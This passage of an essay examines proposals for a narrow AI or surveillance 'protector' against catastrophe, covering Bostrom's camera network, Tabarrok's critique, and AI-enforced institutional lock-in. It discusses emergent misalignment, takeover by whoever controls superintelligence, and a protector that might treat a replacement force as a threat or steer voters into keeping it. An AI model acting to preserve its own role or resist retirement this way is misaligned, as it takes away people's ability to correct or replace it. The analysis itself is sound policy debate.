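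On Earth, existing property at least offers a default that most people understand. In space nobody owns anything yet, so the founders would have to decide who gets what if talks fail. Some powers might reject the watchman if they expected to do better without it. Neyman hoped to leave such questions to wiser people later, but the founders may have to answer some of them before they can agree on a treaty.

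A narrow protector might also fail to be neutral. Researchers have found that training an AI to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others, which they call emergent misalignment. A reader inferred that an AI trained to be a good protector would probably pick up other values too, and that governments would notice and not trust it to be impartial. The finding is a reason to doubt that an AI trained for a narrow job will have equally narrow values, though it comes from models far weaker than a superintelligence, and people who had solved alignment would presumably have dealt with the problem.

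### A surveillance system on standby

Bostrom describes a permanent protector that doesn't need a superintelligence, a worldwide system of wearable cameras. It might cost roughly $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. Governments could build it in advance and use only a small part of its capacity until somebody discovered an easy method of mass destruction.

He also limits what the system is for. His argument supports very reliably stopping acts that a very large majority of people strongly condemn, such as destroying a city, but not enforcing tax law or public morals. Likewise, the global institutions he has in mind need to prevent devastating conflicts between states, but they need not make states cooperate on anything else.

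Governments would have a financial incentive to loosen this limit. Bostrom expects the system to pay for itself even if it never prevents a catastrophe, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so save money on police, courts and prisons. A government that kept the system narrow would forgo those savings, so it would be under some pressure to use its trillion-dollar camera network against crimes like burglary too.

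Even a system that targeted only one crime could affect many innocent people. Bostrom mentions that frightened governments without full surveillance might imprison anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Close to that threshold, there would be about 99 innocent prisoners for every real attacker. If the apocalyptic residual were 8,000 people, catching all of them this way could mean imprisoning nearly 800,000 others. Bostrom doesn't recommend this, but he thinks the public would probably support it after losing a few great cities. A milder version would make only people on a list of likely suspects wear the cameras.

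To prevent abuse, he suggests dividing control of the system among several independent bodies, which would all have to give permission before it could operate. Officials would see only the information they needed, with names and faces removed where possible. In one variant, software sends a suspicious recording, without identifying details, to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities receive the full version only if at least 10 of the citizens think it needs investigating.

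Requiring more permissions reduces the risk of misuse but makes the system less likely to start in an emergency. Suppose there are five bodies, each with a 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to misuse the system. If all five have to agree, the chance of misuse is 1 in 100,000. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of failing to respond in an emergency, the system will start only 59 per cent of the time. If any three of the five are enough, it will start 99 per cent of the time, but the chance of misuse rises to about 0.9 per cent.

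These figures optimistically assume that the bodies fail independently. A government that can intimidate one can probably intimidate the others, and an emergency that stops one from responding may well affect them all.

Standby also depends on somebody noticing a dangerous discovery and turning the system on before anyone uses the discovery. A secret superintelligence project might go unnoticed until it had succeeded, so a protector that had to stop rival projects would need to keep at least some of its cameras and chip inspections running all the time.

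### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom calls the main danger "turnkey totalitarianism". Once the cameras and response teams exist, a ruler who wants total control only has to switch them on. He adds that the safeguards might contain flaws that appear only after years of normal use, and that other governments might copy the surveillance without the safeguards.

He replies first that a surveillance system that careful people designed in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely, by taking the place of a worse one. Cameras are getting cheaper, and governments may drift into total surveillance anyway or rush into it after an attack. His second reply is that even if the system made totalitarianism somewhat more likely, protection against weapons that anyone can make might justify the added risk. The first reply depends on the careful system preventing the careless one. The careful system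 might instead make the careless one easier to build, by training the engineers and getting the public used to surveillance.

Some of Neyman's readers thought an AI inspector could help. A human inspector who searches a house for biological weapons can't forget the other things he saw there, but people could erase an AI inspector's memory after each search, so that only a report on weapons left the building. Another reader replied that people have good reason to distrust anyone who claims to be searching homes only for biological weapons. The claim might be true at first, but once the searches are routine, somebody will want to use them for other purposes. Erasing the inspector's memory wouldn't prevent this, because a government could change the inspector's instructions.

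### Why the job grows

A protector's reach can grow without anyone changing its instructions. Suppose the law allows it to interfere only with activities that could kill a million people. Today that covers very few activities, such as enriching uranium or growing certain microbes. If a desktop machine could one day make a deadly virus, the same law would cover everyone who owned one. If training a dangerous AI came to require only a few chips, the law would also cover home computers, and the protector would be operating inside people's homes.

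The protector would also have to forbid some research before anybody knew the results, and its reasons would be hard to check because explaining why a line of research is dangerous tells people where the danger lies (Szilard's dilemma). It might have to ban a branch of chemistry without saying why, and people couldn't easily tell whether the ban was wise, mistaken or self-serving. A few trusted reviewers could examine the evidence in secret, but everyone else would have to take their word for it.

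Neyman's proposal already goes beyond stopping wars and plagues. He would have the watchman prevent anyone from claiming large parts of space too early. Suppose England had given other powers all of Canada in 1700 in return for the rest of the galaxy. He thinks nobody should honour that treaty today, because the rulers of 1700 couldn't speak for later generations and had no idea what they were trading. So if Singapore tried to buy a large share of the universe now and sent out probes to settle it, the watchman should stop them. He would also have it prevent AI-enforced dictatorships from becoming permanent and stop countries from using extortion in negotiations, for example by threatening to insult another people's religion.

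A reader thought these extra duties were unnecessary and would drive governments away. Later generations could ignore a silly claim to the galaxy, just as most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands between them. That argument is less convincing if the claimant's machines have already occupied the territory. Most bargaining involves some kind of pressure, so a watchman that banned underhanded tactics such as extortion would have to judge nearly every important deal between countries.

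Each of the extra duties is sensible, because people could lose most of what they value without a war. Other readers pointed out dangers that even Neyman's longer list might miss. One country might use a superintelligence to wreck another's culture with propaganda, or people might gradually lose control of their affairs to AIs that never broke a rule. A protector that ignored propaganda could let a catastrophe happen, but to police it, the protector would have to decide which attempts to persuade people are legitimate, and its role would then hardly be narrow.

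Neyman suggests dividing the job among several AIs. One could guard against biological threats, another could stop unsafe AI, and a third could mediate between governments. Alternatively, one could choose an action, a second could check that it was within the watchman's powers, and a third could carry it out. The checker is the most promising part, because one AI would be specifically responsible for noticing when the watchman's role had expanded. However, it would have to be strong enough to stop the AI that acts, and different enough from it not to make the same mistakes.

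If neither China nor the United States trusted a single watchman, a Chinese one could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. Neyman notes that the two might disagree about Taiwan, with no higher authority to settle it. A reader preferred watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to the one they liked best, and thought it would be an advantage if some were lax. This would limit tyranny, but people in a single lax territory could release a plague or a rival superintelligence on all the others.

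### When the protector is the catastrophe

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about technological progress, argues that a global surveillance state would probably cause more danger than it prevented. Governments have caused many of the deadliest events in history by killing or starving their own people. A world government with Bostrom's cameras would be better able to do this than any of those governments, and its victims would have no foreign country to flee to.

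Tabarrok compares such a state to a badly aligned AI. Whatever its purpose, it has to stay in power to achieve it, so it has reason to crush dissent and to blame minorities when things go wrong. It would suppress more technology than safety required, because a stagnant society is easier to rule than a growing one. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom says a global institution might keep some nuclear weapons after countries had given up theirs, in case one tried to rebuild its own. Tabarrok also points out that Bostrom's surveillance scheme needs powerful AI.

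Tabarrok also doubts that a state able to prevent disasters would choose to do so. Economists have long considered farm subsidies wasteful, but almost every country has them because they benefit a small, well-organised group. A world government would be a far bigger prize for such groups. He would rather rely on rapid, decentralised progress to produce vaccines and other antidotes.

Some of his readers replied that antidotes can't help against the worst type of black ball, because by Bostrom's definition it devastates civilisation unless people leave the default condition. They are right about the definition, but a definition doesn't show that any such technology exists. A better objection was that an antidote has to be distributed as well as discovered. The defence may have to be everywhere all the time, because an attacker has to use a new weapon only once, in one place.

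Another reader suggested that people might need unusually strong surveillance only during a dangerous period. Tabarrok replied that this works only if people have a reliable way to take the powers back afterwards, and that Bostrom doesn't offer one. This is Tabarrok's strongest argument, and it applies to any protector that people hope to retire, including the night watchman.

A third reader thought that a state with immensely powerful AI would have no need to kill dissidents or scapegoat anyone, because nobody could threaten it. Tabarrok answered that this comes close to assuming that an aligned superintelligence is in charge, in which case things go well almost by definition. That answer is fair when applied to Bostrom, who was writing about human governments, but Neyman does assume an aligned superintelligence. If that assumption holds, much of Tabarrok's historical evidence is weaker,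 because a well-aligned machine has no relatives to enrich and doesn't need scapegoats.

The people who write the protector's instructions still have human flaws, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse count a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers of advanced AI, and think that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to improve explosively. A narrow mandate doesn't make capture much less harmful, because the protector must be able to defeat any army, and anyone who managed to change its instructions could use that power to rule the world.

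A single protector might also break down, and after a century of peace, countries might have no armies or intelligence services able to replace it. Keeping some human capacity in reserve would help, but the protector would have to allow it, and it might treat a force strong enough to replace it as a threat.

### Institutions that don't wear out

Tyrannies have so far come to an end partly because tyrants die and their successors want different things. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. William MacAskill summarises how in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose that one country or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely:

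1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It puts the AGI in charge of enforcement, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. As the AGIs that do the daily work learn and change, it reloads the original from time to time to check that they still have the same goals.

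MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what they meant by the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

The copies make accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose there are ten sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of destruction in a year, and the surviving sites replace any lost copy. If the accidents are unrelated, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. The main dangers to the institution would then be a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attempt to end it. But copying also preserves mistakes, so if the designers gave the AGI a slightly wrong goal, it would still have that goal after a million years.

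Two countries could make a permanent treaty in the same way, by having all their military and police AIs enforce it and letting each side inspect the other's AIs. This is very close to Neyman's watchman. The same system could keep a dictatorship in place equally well, depending on what the founders write and how easily people can change it later.

Neyman thinks the watchman can avoid locking in anything important, because it mostly keeps the peace and leaves other decisions open. He accepts that badly chosen duties could lock something in, for instance by giving today's great powers a permanent role. But avoiding lock-in is hard under the definition MacAskill takes from Finnveden and his colleagues, in which a feature of the world is locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Launching a watchman could then lock in a great deal even if it never gave anyone an order, because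 it would make conquest, and perhaps most changes of border, very unlikely from then on. People may welcome that, but they would still be making a large decision for everyone who comes later.

MacAskill also wants to count cases in which powerful people could change a system but never do. An amendment rule may therefore exist forever without anyone using it. He expects technology to make this more likely, because leaders might live indefinitely and governments might be able to choose the values of the AIs they create, and perhaps of children. If the major powers filled their countries with citizens designed to approve of the guardian, nobody would ever propose changing it, and the consensus would look free.

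The founders could write an expiry date into the treaty, and MacAskill notes that AI-enforced treaties could be useful without lasting indefinitely. But in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025), he also warns of "lock-in escape velocity", where a short period of entrenchment turns into a longer one. In his example, the leaders of a world government can entrench their power for a time. If they used a ten-year term to find a way of staying for twenty, used those twenty to find a way of staying for forty, and kept doubling, their first seven terms would last 1,270 years in total. A protector that refused to serve beyond its expiry date would prevent this, but it would also leave on that date even if people still needed it.

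### Is it still a guardian?

The night watchman has the powers of an AI guardian, even if it has few duties. People who dislike guardianship usually object to living under a machine they can't overrule. Whether the watchman is a guardian in this sense depends on how well the right to amend or replace it works in practice.

Neyman's rules suggest that the protector would accept even a change it expected to end in disaster, since it resists only changes made outside the agreed procedure. But it would know far more than the people voting on whether to retire it, and they would probably have to ask it, or an AI it had inspected, what would happen if they did. It could persuade them to keep it by giving honest but alarming advice.

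Another question is who holds the right. Under Neyman's rule, a citizen of Peru or Kenya might have no say, and one major power could keep the watchman in place against everyone else's wishes. For most of the world, this would be guardianship by the great powers, enforced by a machine. A vote of all countries would be fairer but harder to negotiate, because the great powers have to agree to build the watchman.

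If only another superintelligence can do an AI guardian's job, people can choose which guardian to have but not whether to have one. They could still vote to retire it without a replacement, but the vote would mean little if they expected a plague or a rival superintelligence to follow within a few years. To have a real choice, they would need vaccines, police forces and treaties good enough to keep them alive without a guardian.
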